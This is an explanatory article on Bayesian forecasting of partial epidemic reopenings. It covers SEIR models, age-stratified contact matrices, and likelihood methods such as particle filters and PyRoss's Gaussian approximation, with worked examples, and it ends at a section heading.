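# Bayesian forecasts of partial epidemic reopening from age-stratified data, and why new interventions are hard to predict

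## Epidemic models, reopening and Bayesian forecasts

Epidemic forecasting uses mathematical models and health data to estimate how many infections, hospital admissions or deaths an epidemic will cause in the coming weeks or months. It is especially hard when a government is about to change the restrictions in place. Non-pharmaceutical interventions are measures other than drugs or vaccines that slow transmission, such as closing schools and limiting gatherings. They cause heavy economic and social harm, and governments tend to lift them a few at a time. In a partial reopening, a government lifts or loosens some restrictions and keeps others. Forecasters then have to estimate how many admissions and deaths will follow, and how uncertain those estimates are.

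In the spring of 2021, England had reopened its schools in March, and Step 2 of the government's Roadmap out of lockdown was next. SPI-M-O, a group of academic modellers, advised the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). Its *Summary of further modelling of easing restrictions* (2021) put the reproduction number R, the average number of people whom one typical case infects, between 0.8 and 1.0, compared with between 0.6 and 0.8 before schools reopened. An epidemic grows when R exceeds 1, so R could rise only slightly before the epidemic began to grow, and the estimate did not yet reflect the full effect of reopening schools. The group saw considerable uncertainty about admissions and deaths, and called it critical to evaluate each step before taking the next. SAGE concluded, according to the minutes of *SAGE 85 Meeting*, that Step 2 alone might bring only a modest increase in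 hospitalisations and deaths, with broad credible intervals.

### Compartment models and the reproduction number

Behind an answer of this kind there is usually a compartment model. The modeller sorts the population by disease state and writes down the rate at which people move from one state to the next. In the SIR model the states are susceptible, infectious and removed (people who can no longer catch or transmit the disease). The SEIR model adds an exposed state for people who have caught the infection but cannot yet pass it on. Adhikari, Bolitho and colleagues (2020), in *Inference, prediction and optimization of non-pharmaceutical interventions using compartment models*, set out both models for a population with many age groups. For a single group of N people who all mix alike, their SEIR equations reduce to:

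    dS/dt   = −λS
    dE/dt   = λS − σE
    dI/dt   = σE − γI
    dRem/dt = γI,        where λ = βC × I/N

S, E, I and Rem are the numbers of people in each state. C is the mean number of contacts a person has per day, and β is the probability that a contact with an infectious person infects a susceptible one. A share I/N of a susceptible person's contacts are infectious, which gives a daily infection risk of λ. On average, exposed people become infectious after 1/σ days, and infectious people stop transmitting after a further 1/γ days. Adhikari and colleagues set 1/σ to 2.72 days and 1/γ to 7 days in several of their examples. Without the exposed state, newly infected people go straight into I, which gives the SIR model.

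The reproduction number, R, follows from the same quantities. When nobody is immune, R equals βC/γ, which is the chance of transmission per contact, times contacts per day, times days of infectiousness. If β is 4 per cent, people have ten contacts a day and they stay infectious for a week, R is 2.8. A lockdown that cuts contacts to three a day lowers R to 0.84. A partial reopening that allows four raises it to 1.12, so one extra daily contact per person turns a shrinking epidemic into a growing one. Immunity lowers R because only susceptible people can catch the disease. If a fifth of the population is immune, four contacts a day give an R of 0.90.

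An epidemic's spread depends on who meets whom as well as how often. Adhikari and colleagues calculated an R about two-thirds higher in India than in the United Kingdom, using the same β and seven-day infectious period for both countries. The difference came entirely from age structure and contact patterns. An intervention that suppresses an epidemic in one country could therefore fail in another.

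The choice between an SIR and an SEIR model matters when contacts change. Adhikari and colleagues simulated a lockdown with both models and a refined version of each, using parameters that gave all four comparable growth at the start. The curves were similar before the lockdown and diverged after it. In the models with an exposed state, the number of infectious people kept rising for roughly the incubation time, because people infected earlier were still becoming infectious. A reopening should produce the same lag in reverse. A good fit to past data is therefore weak evidence that a model has the timing of the response right.

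All these models also assume that people within a group mix at random. Adhikari and colleagues conceded that a strict lockdown violates this assumption, because if transmission between households nearly stops, the disease cannot spread through the population no matter how many contacts people have at home. This complicates reopening forecasts, since much of their data comes from lockdowns.

### Why age matters

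For a long time modellers mostly assumed the pattern of contacts rather than measuring it. Mossong (2026), in *On the evolution of the company we keep*, dates the decisive change to 2008 and POLYMOD, a survey in which people in eight European countries kept diaries of whom they met. Goodfellow, Quilty and colleagues (2026) recruited 13,238 people for the newest British survey, *Social contact patterns in the United Kingdom following the COVID-19 pandemic*. Children reported 13.8 contacts a day and adults 7.8, and people mixed strongly with others of their own age. Modellers therefore replace the single number C with a contact matrix, a table of daily contacts between each pair of age groups.

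Restrictions change how contacts are distributed across the age groups in this table, as well as the total number of contacts. *Social Contact Patterns and Age Mixing before and during COVID-19 Pandemic, Greece* found that the clustering of contacts by age disappeared during lockdowns. It returned, mainly among people of school age, when the government relaxed the measures and schools reopened.

The other reason is that severity varies with age. *Variation in the COVID-19 infection–fatality ratio by age, time, and geography* (2022) combined antibody surveys with estimates of deaths from the period before vaccines. The share of infected people who died was lowest at age 7, at 0.0023 per cent, then rose to 0.057 per cent at age 30, 1.0 per cent at 60 and 20.3 per cent at 90. At those rates, two reopenings that each led to 100,000 infections could result in 57 deaths if everyone infected were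 30, or more than 20,000 if they were 90. Fatality rates have since fallen a great deal, but they still rise steeply with age. *Nationwide estimates of SARS‐CoV‐2 infection fatality rates and numbers needed to vaccinate* gives a rate of 0.95 per cent for unvaccinated people aged 85 and over in Austria in 2024, about 350 times the rate for those aged 40 to 59.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

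Nobody observes β or R directly. Modellers infer them from counts of cases, admissions or deaths, which are late and incomplete. Li, Turk and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Bayesian inference of fully stochastic epidemiological models with applications to COVID-19*, considered a Bayesian approach natural for this reason. It lets the modeller express what is unknown as probabilities and revise them as data come in, by Bayes' theorem:

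    p(parameters | data) = p(data | parameters) × p(parameters) / p(data)

The prior, p(parameters), is the probability distribution the modeller assigns to the unknown parameters before using the data. The likelihood, p(data | parameters), is the probability of the observed data for given parameter values. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one gives the posterior on the left-hand side.

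An invented region has 100 hospital admissions in one week and 110 in the next. For simplicity, we assume each case infects others exactly a week later, so R is the ratio of one week's expected admissions to the previous week's count. Earlier outbreaks suggest that R is 0.8, 1.0 or 1.2, with 1.0 twice as probable as either of the others. If weekly counts follow a Poisson distribution around their expected value, the standard choice for counts of independent events, the 110 admissions change the probabilities as follows.

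| R | Prior | Likelihood of 110 admissions | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 25% | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.3% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 0.0234 | 0.0117 | 65.2% |
| 1.2 | 25% | 0.0248 | 0.0062 | 34.5% |

The new count of 110 admissions almost rules out an R of 0.8 but barely distinguishes 1.0 from 1.2. The count is slightly more probable if R is 1.2, and 1.0 remains the more probable value only because the prior favoured it two to one. When data are this weak on a question, the answer depends largely on the choice of prior.

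### From the posterior to a forecast

The region's hospitals want to know about admissions eight weeks from now. For this the forecaster needs the posterior predictive distribution, the distribution of future observations averaged over the posterior for the parameters:

    p(future | data) = ∫ p(future | parameters, data) × p(parameters | data) d(parameters)

The first factor under the integral is the forecast for a given set of parameters, including the randomness in the epidemic itself. The second is the posterior, which weights each forecast by how probable its parameters are.

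In the example, the integral is a sum over three values of R. In eight weeks' time, the region can expect 18 admissions a week if R stays at 0.8, 110 if it stays at 1.0 and 473 if it stays at 1.2. Ignoring random scatter around each figure, the forecast is a 65 per cent chance of about 110 and a 34 per cent chance of about 473, with a mean of 235. A forecaster who used only the most probable value of R would have reported 110. If the hospitals can admit 300 people a week, that forecaster would have missed a one-in-three chance that admissions exceed capacity. Using the posterior mean of R, 1.07, gives 187, which is also under the limit. This is lower than the forecast mean of 235 because growth compounds, so high values of R raise the mean by more than low values reduce it.

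### Forecasts and scenario projections

The eight-week calculation holds only if R stays the same, and a reopening is a decision to change it. The modeller can assume a level of contact after the reopening and work out the consequences, or give a probability to each possible level. In *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024) use this difference to distinguish scenario projections from forecasts. A forecast is an unconditional prediction of what will happen, while a scenario projection describes what would happen if stated assumptions held, usually without giving those assumptions a probability.

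Much of the advice on England's reopening was conditional. SPI-M-O's *Summary of modelling on scenario for easing restrictions* (February 2021) compared four scenarios that differed in how fast restrictions would ease. All four led to a substantial resurgence in hospital admissions and deaths. The size and timing of the resurgence depended critically on very uncertain assumptions about vaccines and behaviour.

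Other documents extended current trends. *Redefining pandemic preparedness* summarises a talk by Marc Baguelin of Imperial College London, who reserves the word "projection" for this case, in which the parameters stay constant. SPI-M-O's *Medium-Term Projections* (2021) was dated 26 May, nine days after Step 3 of the Roadmap. SPI-M-O warned that the projections were "not forecasts or predictions". Infections take weeks to show up as admissions and deaths, so the data could not yet fully reflect the new rules. SPI-M-O advised readers to treat the curves as showing what might have happened without the recent relaxations.

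*Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections* covers the 2026 outbreak of Bundibugyo virus disease, a form of Ebola, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. From a count of 2,073 cases in July, its scenarios reach about 2,435, 3,508 or 10,839 cases by 14 January 2027, depending on whether and how growth slows. The 95 per cent range around the lowest figure, 2,182 to 2,722, measures uncertainty only within that scenario and includes neither of the other two projections.

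Runge and colleagues point out that combining scenario projections gives a proper forecast if the scenarios together cover the full uncertainty about the influential parameters and each is weighted by its probability. This is the same averaging that gives the posterior predictive distribution, with contacts after the reopening as one more unknown. Modellers seldom combine scenarios this way. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub combined projections from many teams, and when Runge and colleagues classified 17 rounds of its work by purpose, they put none in their forecasting class.

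A scenario projection can miss because the scenario didn't match what happened, or because the projection was poorly calibrated given the scenario. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub* assesses the two separately.

A reopening forecast needs the state of the epidemic on the day the rules change, meaning how many people of each age are infectious and how many are still susceptible, and the change in contacts that follows. With the same R, ten times as many infectious people means roughly ten times as many admissions in the following weeks. Data on cases and deaths give direct but delayed evidence about the state of the epidemic. They help predict the change in contacts only to the extent that people have lived under similar rules before, and even then rules are an imperfect guide to behaviour. According to Mossong's comparison, people in the newest survey report 40 per cent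 more contacts than people did in late 2022, even though Britain had no formal restrictions on contacts then.

### PyRoss and its relatives

In one version of the Bayesian method, a single software library, PyRoss, handles both parts. Adhikari and colleagues at the University of Cambridge wrote their report on PyRoss in six weeks of April and May 2020 for Rapid Assistance in Modelling the Pandemic (RAMP), an initiative coordinated by the Royal Society. PyRoss represents every intervention as a change in the contact matrix. Adhikari and colleagues argued that, with enough data by age from before and during a lockdown, a modeller could predict the effects of a full reopening or a partial one, for instance with schools still shut and people over 70 still at home. They made an exception for completely new interventions, where the modeller would need prior knowledge of the effect on contacts,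 perhaps from expert judgement.

PyRoss is one of several epidemic models. When SAGE considered Step 3 in May 2021, it received SPI-M-O's *Summary of further modelling of easing restrictions* (2021) and papers from Imperial College London, the University of Warwick and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. Epidemic models differ in how they treat chance. Li and colleagues describe a common approach in which the disease follows a fixed curve and all the randomness is in the reporting of cases. This is fast but can bias the results. Simulating a fully random epidemic many times avoids that bias but takes much more computing. For PyRoss, Li and colleagues chose a method between these two, an approximation that keeps the randomness of transmission but works well only in large populations.

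Adhikari and colleagues estimated that CovidSim, the Imperial College simulation behind an influential report of March 2020, has over 600 parameters, and they warned that models with more parameters than the data can determine tend to be "precise but inaccurate". To support this, they imagined a country whose epidemic followed CovidSim exactly. They fitted a very simple SIR-type model, without age groups, to the national totals up to the point where susceptible and infectious people were equal in number, and it predicted the rest of the epidemic reasonably well. This is a fair argument for small models when data are scarce. But the imaginary government never intervened, so the test leaves out the changes in contacts that make a reopening hard to forecast.

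## How a reopening changes contacts in the model

Closing schools, sending office staff home and asking older people to stay indoors reduce different sets of contacts, so a forecast of a partial reopening depends on which contacts return. Modellers record them in the contact matrix C, whose entry C_ij is the mean number of daily contacts that a person in age group i has with people in age group j.

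### Measuring the matrix

POLYMOD is still the most widely used contact survey in epidemic modelling, according to *Sample size in social contact surveys for epidemic modelling and risk prediction*. Mossong, Hens and colleagues (2008) describe its method in *Social Contacts and Mixing Patterns Relevant to the Spread of Infectious Diseases*. Between May 2005 and September 2006, 7,290 people each kept a paper diary for one randomly assigned day. They listed everyone they had touched or exchanged at least three words with face to face. For each contact, they recorded the person's known or estimated age, where they met, and how long they spent together. Parents filled in the diaries for young children.

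The diaries contained 97,904 contacts, or 13.4 per person. Children aged 10 to 14 had the most, at 18.2 a day, and people aged 70 and over had the fewest, at 6.9. About 23 per cent of contacts took place at home, 21 per cent at work, 14 per cent at school and 16 per cent during leisure. People tended to meet others of their own age, most strongly between the ages of 5 and 24. Contacts between parents and children appear in the matrix as two fainter bands, 30 to 35 years either side of the diagonal.

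Under this definition, someone who spends an hour on a crowded bus without speaking has no contacts. Mossong and colleagues thought such encounters were probably less risky than conversation or touch, but they wanted more research on which contacts matter for which diseases. The chance that a contact transmits an infection also depends on how long it lasts and where it happens, as *Relevance of social contact definitions for use in infectious disease transmission modeling* points out, but a matrix of contact counts includes neither.

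Where no contact survey exists, modellers have to estimate the matrix. *Projecting social contact matrices in 152 countries* did this by combining POLYMOD's European contact diaries with data on households, workplaces and schools. Adhikari and colleagues used matrices from that kind of projection, so their finding that R would be much higher in India than in the United Kingdom depends partly on those diaries.

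A contact between a child and an adult counts once for each of them. The total number of contacts that group i has with group j must therefore equal the total that group j has with group i. This is the reciprocity condition:

    N_i C_ij = N_j C_ji

N_i is the number of people in group i. Survey answers rarely satisfy the condition exactly. Suppose 25 young people report nine adult contacts each, while the 75 adults around them report 2.6 young contacts each. The totals are 225 and 195. Munday, Jarvis and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating the impact of reopening schools on the reproduction number of SARS-CoV-2*, resolved such conflicts by averaging the two totals. Here the average is 210, which gives 8.4 contacts per young person and 2.8 per adult.

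### From contacts to the reproduction number

With several age groups, each group has its own daily risk of infection. For a susceptible person in group i it is:

    λ_i = β_i × Σ_j C_ij × I_j / N_j

β_i, the group's susceptibility, is β with a separate value for each age group. The sum is the number of infectious people the person meets in a day.

R is harder to define here than in a single group, because an infected child and an infected adult infect different numbers of people, of different ages. Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Roberts (2009), in *The construction of next-generation matrices for compartmental epidemic models*, derive it from a next-generation matrix, K. The entry K_ij is the number of people in group i whom one newly infected person in group j can be expected to infect. One infectious person in group j raises the daily risk of everyone in group i by β_i C_ij / N_j. Multiplying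 this by the number of susceptible people in group i, and by the infectious period of 1/γ days, gives:

    K_ij = β_i × C_ij × (S_i / N_j) × (1/γ)

If nearly everyone is susceptible, S_i is close to N_i, and reciprocity reduces the expression to β_i C_ji / γ.

Multiplying the current infections in each age group by K gives the next generation of infections. After a few generations the age mix settles, and each generation is then a fixed multiple of the one before. That multiple is R, the largest eigenvalue of K. Mossong and colleagues found that the age mix settled within five generations with the POLYMOD matrices. If all age groups are equally susceptible, R is β/γ times the largest eigenvalue of C.

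### A factor for each setting

PyRoss divides contacts into four settings (home, work, school and everything else) and multiplies each part of the matrix by a contact factor:

    C(t) = a_H(t) C_H + a_W(t) C_W + a_S(t) C_S + a_O(t) C_O

A factor of 1 means normal contacts and a factor of 0 means none. Closing schools sets a_S to 0, and partly reopening them sets it between 0 and 1.

In this invented population, a quarter of people are young and the rest are adults. The split of contacts between settings is also invented, and a different split of the same total would give different results.

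| Contacts per person per day | All | Home | School | Work | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young with young | 18 | 3 | 12 | 0 | 3 |
| Young with adults | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Adults with young | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Adults with adults | 12 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 |

Each column is a two-by-two contact matrix that satisfies reciprocity. Susceptibility is 0.02 in both groups, the infectious period is seven days, and nearly everyone is susceptible. R is therefore 0.14 (0.02 × 7) times the largest eigenvalue of the active matrix, which includes only the contacts that the rules still allow.

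Suppose that a lockdown leaves only home contacts, and the government then reopens schools with a factor of 0.5. Adding half the school matrix to the home matrix gives:

    C = [ 9  3 ]
        [ 1  3 ]

For a two-by-two matrix, the largest eigenvalue follows from the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) and the determinant:

    trace       = 9 + 3 = 12
    determinant = 9 × 3 − 3 × 1 = 24
    eigenvalue  = ½ × (12 + √(12² − 4 × 24)) = 9.46
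    R           = 0.14 × 9.46 = 1.32

The same calculation gives R for the other cases.

| Active contacts | Mean contacts per person | Largest eigenvalue | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything open | 18.00 | 21.00 | 2.94 |
| Home only | 4.50 | 4.73 | 0.66 |
| Home, and schools at half | 6.00 | 9.46 | 1.32 |
| Home, and workplaces at half | 6.75 | 6.79 | 0.95 |

Reopening workplaces brings back more contacts than reopening schools, but only reopening schools raises R above 1. This happens because school contacts are concentrated in a quarter of the population, whose members mostly meet each other. A model without age groups would multiply 0.14 by the mean number of contacts and get an R of 0.84 for the school reopening, so it would wrongly predict that the epidemic would keep shrinking.

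The effects of separate measures on R also cannot simply be added together. Half-opening workplaces raises R by 0.29 if schools are closed, but only by 0.05, to 1.37, if schools are already half open. A modeller therefore has to calculate R for all the measures together.

The new R also takes time to show in the data. Under the home-only lockdown, about 37 of every 100 infections are in young people. If schools then open at half, those 100 infections lead to 97 in the next generation, then 116, then 149. Infections don't grow at first because most infected people are adults, whose contacts haven't increased. Munday and colleagues expected a similar delay after real school reopenings, with R changing gradually as the age mix of infections shifted.

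The predicted R depends heavily on how the modeller translates a rule into a factor. "Schools at half" could mean that every pupil attends and meets half as many others, as in the table. But if half the pupils stay at home each day, and those who attend meet half as many others, the average pupil has a quarter of the usual school contacts, and R is 0.95 instead of 1.32. In May 2020, the modelling in *The impact of school reopening on the spread of COVID-19 in England* suggested that reopening with half-sized classes was unlikely to push R above 1. Modellers can get a better factor by asking people who work in schools, as *A novel approach for evaluating contact patterns and risk mitigation strategies* did with teachers.

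The home-only case also shows a problem with assuming random mixing in a strict lockdown. If susceptibility were 0.05 instead of 0.02, R with home contacts only would be 1.66, and the model would predict a growing epidemic even though people met no one outside their own household. Adhikari and colleagues suggested treating whole households as the units that become infected. In such a model, reopening schools would also matter because pupils' contacts connect households that a lockdown had separated. Munday and colleagues acknowledged that their matrices could not capture these links between households.

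### A factor for each age group

Some rules apply to people of a certain age wherever they go. No choice of four setting factors can keep people over 70 at home while everyone else goes out. For rules of this kind the modeller can give each age group its own factor, and replace C_ij with:

    a_i C_ij a_j

The formula multiplies the two groups' activity factors because a contact needs two people. If adults halve their social activity and young people change nothing, contacts between young people and adults fall by half. Contacts among adults fall to a quarter, because each adult goes out half as much and finds half as many other adults out. Multiplying the factors also preserves reciprocity, which using a_i alone would break.

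Scaling contacts by age factors assumes that people cut back equally on contacts with everyone, so that only the other person's factor makes a difference. But in a lockdown, people stop seeing colleagues and classmates and still see their families. In the invented population, factors of 0.41 for young people and 0.5 for adults correctly reproduce home-only contacts within each age group. But they give a young person 1.8 adult contacts a day instead of the 3 in the home matrix, and they put R at 0.57 instead of 0.66. Age factors tend to underestimate contact between generations in a lockdown, which matters for a disease that is far more dangerous to the old.

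Setting factors preserve family contacts but apply a rule's effect equally to all ages in a setting. A modeller can add age factors within each setting, but then has more unknowns to estimate.

### Contacts during closures and reopenings

CoMix, an online survey based on POLYMOD, ran in 21 European countries between March 2020 and March 2022 (*Social contact patterns during the COVID-19 pandemic in 21 European countries*). Gimma, Munday and colleagues (2022), in *Changes in social contacts in England during the COVID-19 pandemic*, analysed 101,350 responses from the survey's first year in England. The table compares each age group's mean contacts with its mean during the first lockdown, from March to early June 2020.

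| Period | Ages 5–17 | Ages 18–59 | Ages 60+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lockdown easing, June–July 2020 | 1.14 | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| Relaxed rules, school holidays, August 2020 | 1.36 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Relaxed rules, schools open, September–October 2020 | 3.03 | 1.42 | 1.33 |
| Second lockdown, schools open, November 2020 | 2.80 | 1.06 | 1.02 |
| Third lockdown, schools closed, January–March 2021 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
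| Third lockdown, schools open, March 2021 | 2.19 | 0.96 | 0.87 |

People's contacts followed the rules only loosely. Schools partly reopened in June 2020, but most parents said their children were still learning at home, and children's contacts hardly rose. Adults' contacts did not rise until August, when the government began to subsidise restaurant meals, though the timing alone does not prove that the subsidy was the cause. Even at their summer peak, adults under 60 reported 4.9 contacts a day, compared with 11.4 in the British part of POLYMOD. School-age children came much closer to normal, reporting 15.1 in September compared with 15.4 in POLYMOD. Gimma and colleagues advised some caution in comparing the two surveys, which used different questionnaires and methods.

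Past behaviour under similar rules is a better guide to a reopening than setting every factor back to 1, which would have produced a badly wrong forecast when the first lockdown eased. Munday and colleagues used past behaviour to project what would happen when English schools reopened in March 2021. They compared the matrix from November 2020, a lockdown with schools open, with the matrix from January 2021, a lockdown with schools closed. Adults' contacts were similar in both, but children met between 6.3 and 16.7 other children a day in November, depending on the region, and between 1.8 and 2.6 in January.

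The expected change in R is the ratio of the two contact matrices' largest eigenvalues, after adjusting for susceptibility and infectiousness by age. If children were as susceptible and infectious as adults, reopening would multiply R by 2.1 to 2.3. Under four other, more realistic assumptions, which made children less susceptible, it would multiply R by 1.3 to 1.9. If R started at 0.8, it would then rise to between 1.0 and 1.5. Uncertainty about susceptibility therefore had a large effect on the predicted R, even with good contact data from before and after a closure.

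The November matrix was also an imperfect guide to contacts. Gimma and colleagues found that when schools reopened, children's contacts rose to 2.19 times their level in the first lockdown, about a fifth below the November figure of 2.80. Munday and colleagues noticed that children also had more contacts outside school when schools were open, perhaps through after-school childcare or because families followed the rules less closely. A model that changes only the school factor would leave out these extra contacts.

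Modellers without a survey can try to estimate the factors from data on the epidemic. McCarthy, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the shift in social contact patterns in response to non-pharmaceutical interventions*, fitted an age-structured model to reported cases in Ontario as the province tightened its rules, and estimated that average contacts fell from 12.27 to 6.58 a day. Combining their estimates for successive phases gives final factors of about 0.4 for workplaces, 0.15 for the wider community and 1.5 for homes. The home factor is surprising, since English adults reported little change in their contacts at home. People in Ontario may have spent more time with the same relatives, which raises the risk of infection without adding contacts. Fitting a model to cases does not easily distinguish riskier contacts from more numerous ones.

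Masks cause the same difficulty in the other direction. Adhikari and colleagues absorbed any change in the risk per contact into the contact matrix, which is convenient because only the product of the two affects transmission. But the factor then no longer matches the contacts people record in their diaries. If contacts in shops return to 80 per cent of normal and masks cut the risk of each by a quarter, the survey gives a factor of 0.8, but the model should use 0.6. In England, Gimma and colleagues found that mask wearing among adults under 60 who met people outside their household rose from about 12 per cent at the end of March 2020 to between 73 and 86 per cent from August onwards.

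### Fine age detail from coarse answers

People often don't know exactly how old their contacts are. COVIMOD, a German survey based on CoMix, asked participants to choose an age band, usually five or ten years wide. *Estimating fine age structure and time trends in human contact patterns* (Dan, Chen and colleagues, 2022) estimates contacts by single year of age from these answers.

The method relies on knowing adult participants' exact ages. Suppose a 37-year-old reports a contact aged 55 to 64. That answer constrains only the total number of contacts across those ten years of age. But 58-year-olds in the survey also report their contacts with people aged 35 to 44. Because contacts are reciprocal, the estimate for contacts between 37-year-olds and 58-year-olds must be consistent with both sets of answers. If the survey covers every age, reciprocity nearly halves the number of unknown contact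 rates.

That still leaves more unknowns than the answers can determine, so Dan and colleagues added a prior under which contact rates vary smoothly. Some of the fine detail in the estimates therefore comes from the prior. Contacts cluster among people of the same age and between parents and children, so the team defined the prior by a person's age and the age gap to the contact. In simulated surveys of 2,000 people with pre-pandemic habits, this gave a mean error of 0.044 contacts a day for each pair of ages, compared with 0.090 for a prior defined on the two ages directly. They warned that it might suit workplaces or public transport less well, because the age gap may matter little there.

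The method also corrects for reporting fatigue. People who answer the survey repeatedly tend to list fewer contacts each time, which can hide part of the increase after a reopening. New participants joined in most rounds, so Dan and colleagues could estimate the effect by comparing them with repeat participants, and then remove it.

The corrected estimates show that contacts in Germany recovered unevenly between the end of April and the start of July 2020. By the last round, people aged 70 had about as many contacts as before the pandemic, while younger people still had far fewer. People aged 35 mostly gained contacts with older and slightly younger people, and hardly any with people their own age, whom they had continued to see during the lockdown. A model that restores the same share of lost contacts to everyone could at best get the total right, and would assign too few of the new contacts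 to the people most likely to die.

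## How the forecast is computed

Modellers take seven steps to turn deaths by age, a contact matrix and a compartment model into a range of future deaths or admissions. The inference window is the period whose data they fit.

The forecast uses the number of people in each age group, a contact matrix for normal times, the restrictions planned for the reopening, and counts of deaths, cases or admissions by age during the inference window.

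1. Choose the compartments and give every unknown a prior. The unknowns include susceptibility by age, the rates of progression, the contact factors during the window, and the number of people in each compartment when it began.
2. Choose a way to compute the likelihood of the observed counts for any set of parameter values.
3. Draw several hundred sets of parameter values from the posterior.
4. For each set, draw the numbers of susceptible, exposed and infectious people of each age at the end of the window.
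5. For each set, choose the contact factors after the reopening, either by assumption or by drawing them from a probability distribution.
6. Simulate the epidemic forward from that state with the new contact matrix.
7. For each future date, sort the simulated counts and read off the median and outer quantiles, such as the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

Output: a set of simulated futures, with a median and an interval for each date.

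Averaging over the simulated futures approximates the integral for the posterior predictive distribution. Adhikari and colleagues used 500 simulated futures in a worked example for PyRoss. The 97.5th percentile then depends on the dozen or so futures with the highest values, so the ends of the interval are less precise than the median.

### Three ways to compute the likelihood

Many different epidemics could have produced the same series of deaths. Computing the exact likelihood requires adding up the probabilities of them all, which is rarely possible, so modellers simplify the epidemic model or approximate the sum.

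The simplest method assumes that the parameters fully determine the course of the epidemic. The modeller solves the differential equations once for each set of parameters to get the expected deaths in each week. A Poisson distribution, or a negative binomial if the counts vary more than a Poisson allows, then gives the probability of the observed deaths. This method treats any gap between expected and observed deaths as reporting error, even if it came from chance in who infected whom.

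Leaving chance out of a transmission model can exaggerate the differences between places. *Noise Is Not Error* compares two versions of a growth model fitted to Ebola counts from several counties, identical except that one included chance in transmission. The deterministic version put the standard deviation of growth rates between counties at 0.16. The stochastic version fitted better and put it at 0.03, so most of the apparent difference between counties was probably due to chance.

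The error is worse if the modeller fits cumulative totals, because a mistake in one week's count stays in every later total. In *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015) fitted deterministic models to cumulative counts from simulated outbreaks. Their 99 per cent confidence intervals for R contained the true value only about a quarter of the time. Fitting to cumulative counts was common during the West African Ebola epidemic. According to the review *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, published intervals for R were typically about 85 per cent narrower when modellers had used them.

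With a fully stochastic model, the modeller could in principle average the probability of the data over many simulated epidemics, but this average is very erratic because the simulations take no account of the data and most end up far from it, as *Iterated filtering methods for Markov process epidemic models* (2017) explains. A particle filter, also called sequential Monte Carlo, corrects the simulations along the way. It runs a few hundred simulated epidemics, called particles, up to the first observation and weights each by the probability it gives to that observation. It then copies the particles with high weights, drops those with low weights, and continues to the next observation.

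Suppose 10 people die in a week, and four particles predict 5, 8, 10 and 20 deaths. The Poisson probabilities of 10 deaths are 0.018, 0.099, 0.125 and 0.006. Their average, 0.062, is the estimated likelihood for that week. The next week starts mainly from copies of the particles that predicted 8 and 10. Multiplying the weekly estimates gives the likelihood for the whole window.

Particle filters need a lot of computation because the modeller must run a new set of simulations for every set of parameters. *Assessment of Simulation-based Inference Methods for Stochastic Compartmental Models in Epidemiological Research* (Wieland, Waßmuth and colleagues, 2025) used 200 particles for each of 200,000 sets of parameters, or 40 million simulated epidemics per data set. Treating the number of people in each compartment as a continuous quantity kept this feasible. Methods that simulate every infection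 become impractical above a few thousand people, according to *Accelerating Bayesian inference for stochastic epidemic models using incidence data* (Golightly, Wadkin and colleagues, 2023). Wieland and colleagues also trained neural networks on simulated epidemics to estimate the posterior directly, which was about ten times faster than the particle filter but slightly biased for the SIR model.

Li and colleagues avoided repeated simulation by using a property of large populations. Random deviations from the average epidemic are then relatively small and roughly follow a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution. This gives a formula for the likelihood:

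    log L(θ) ≈ −½ × [ Δᵀ G⁻¹ Δ + ln det(2πG/N) ],     Δ = (Y − Ȳ)/√N

θ is the set of parameters and N is the size of the population. Y lists all the observed counts, for every age group and date, and Ȳ lists the counts that the deterministic equations predict. G is the covariance matrix of the scaled deviations Δ. Its diagonal entries measure how far each count tends to stray from its prediction, and its other entries measure how far pairs of counts stray together. The first term in the brackets penalises parameters that predict the data badly, and the second penalises those that predict a wide scatter.

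The off-diagonal entries matter because chance events early in an epidemic affect its later course. Suppose a model predicts 100 deaths in each of two weeks, with a standard deviation of 20, and 120 people die in both. If the two deviations were independent, this outcome would be 0.37 times as probable as a perfect match. With a correlation of 0.75, it would be 0.57 times as probable, because a high first week makes a high second week likely. A modeller who wrongly assumed independence would overestimate how much new evidence the second week provides.

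PyRoss calculates G from the model itself, starting from Σ, the covariance matrix of the compartments at a single time:

    dΣ/dt = JΣ + ΣJᵀ + B

J describes how a small excess of people in one compartment changes the flows into and out of the others. B adds the randomness introduced by each infection and recovery. A related equation describes how deviations evolve over time, which gives the correlations between dates.

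The forecast requires no random simulation, but the number of entries in Σ grows with the square of the number of compartments. With the 128 compartments Li and colleagues used for England and Wales, Σ has 8,256 distinct entries. On a desktop computer, finding the best-fitting parameters took minutes and sampling the posterior took several days.

The approximation becomes inaccurate when few people are infectious. If five people are infectious and R is 1.2, the outbreak dies out by chance about 40 per cent of the time in a simple SIR model. A Gaussian distribution centred on steady growth cannot represent this. Similar errors occur near the end of an outbreak. In *Sequential Bayesian inference for stochastic epidemic models of cumulative incidence* (2024), forecasts from a Gaussian approximation of this kind tended to be too high for the last five non-zero counts.

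Li and colleagues also warned that the formula is accurate only if the data lie within a few standard deviations of the prediction, so it is unreliable for models that fit badly. The assumption of random mixing is another weakness, because people's behaviour is correlated, which probably makes counts vary more than the formula allows. The model may then fit noise as if it were signal. Li and colleagues suggested adding a term for this extra variation.

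| Method | Work for each set of parameters | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic epidemic, noisy reporting | Solve one set of equations | Treats chance in transmission as reporting error |
| Stochastic epidemic, particle filter | Run hundreds of simulations | Too slow for large models with many parameters |
| Gaussian approximation | Solve the equations for the average and for Σ | Fails when few people are infectious |

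The Gaussian approximation is reasonable for a national reopening with thousands of infectious people, but a particle filter is safer for a reopening in one small town or after the disease has been nearly eliminated.

### Sampling parameters and hidden infections

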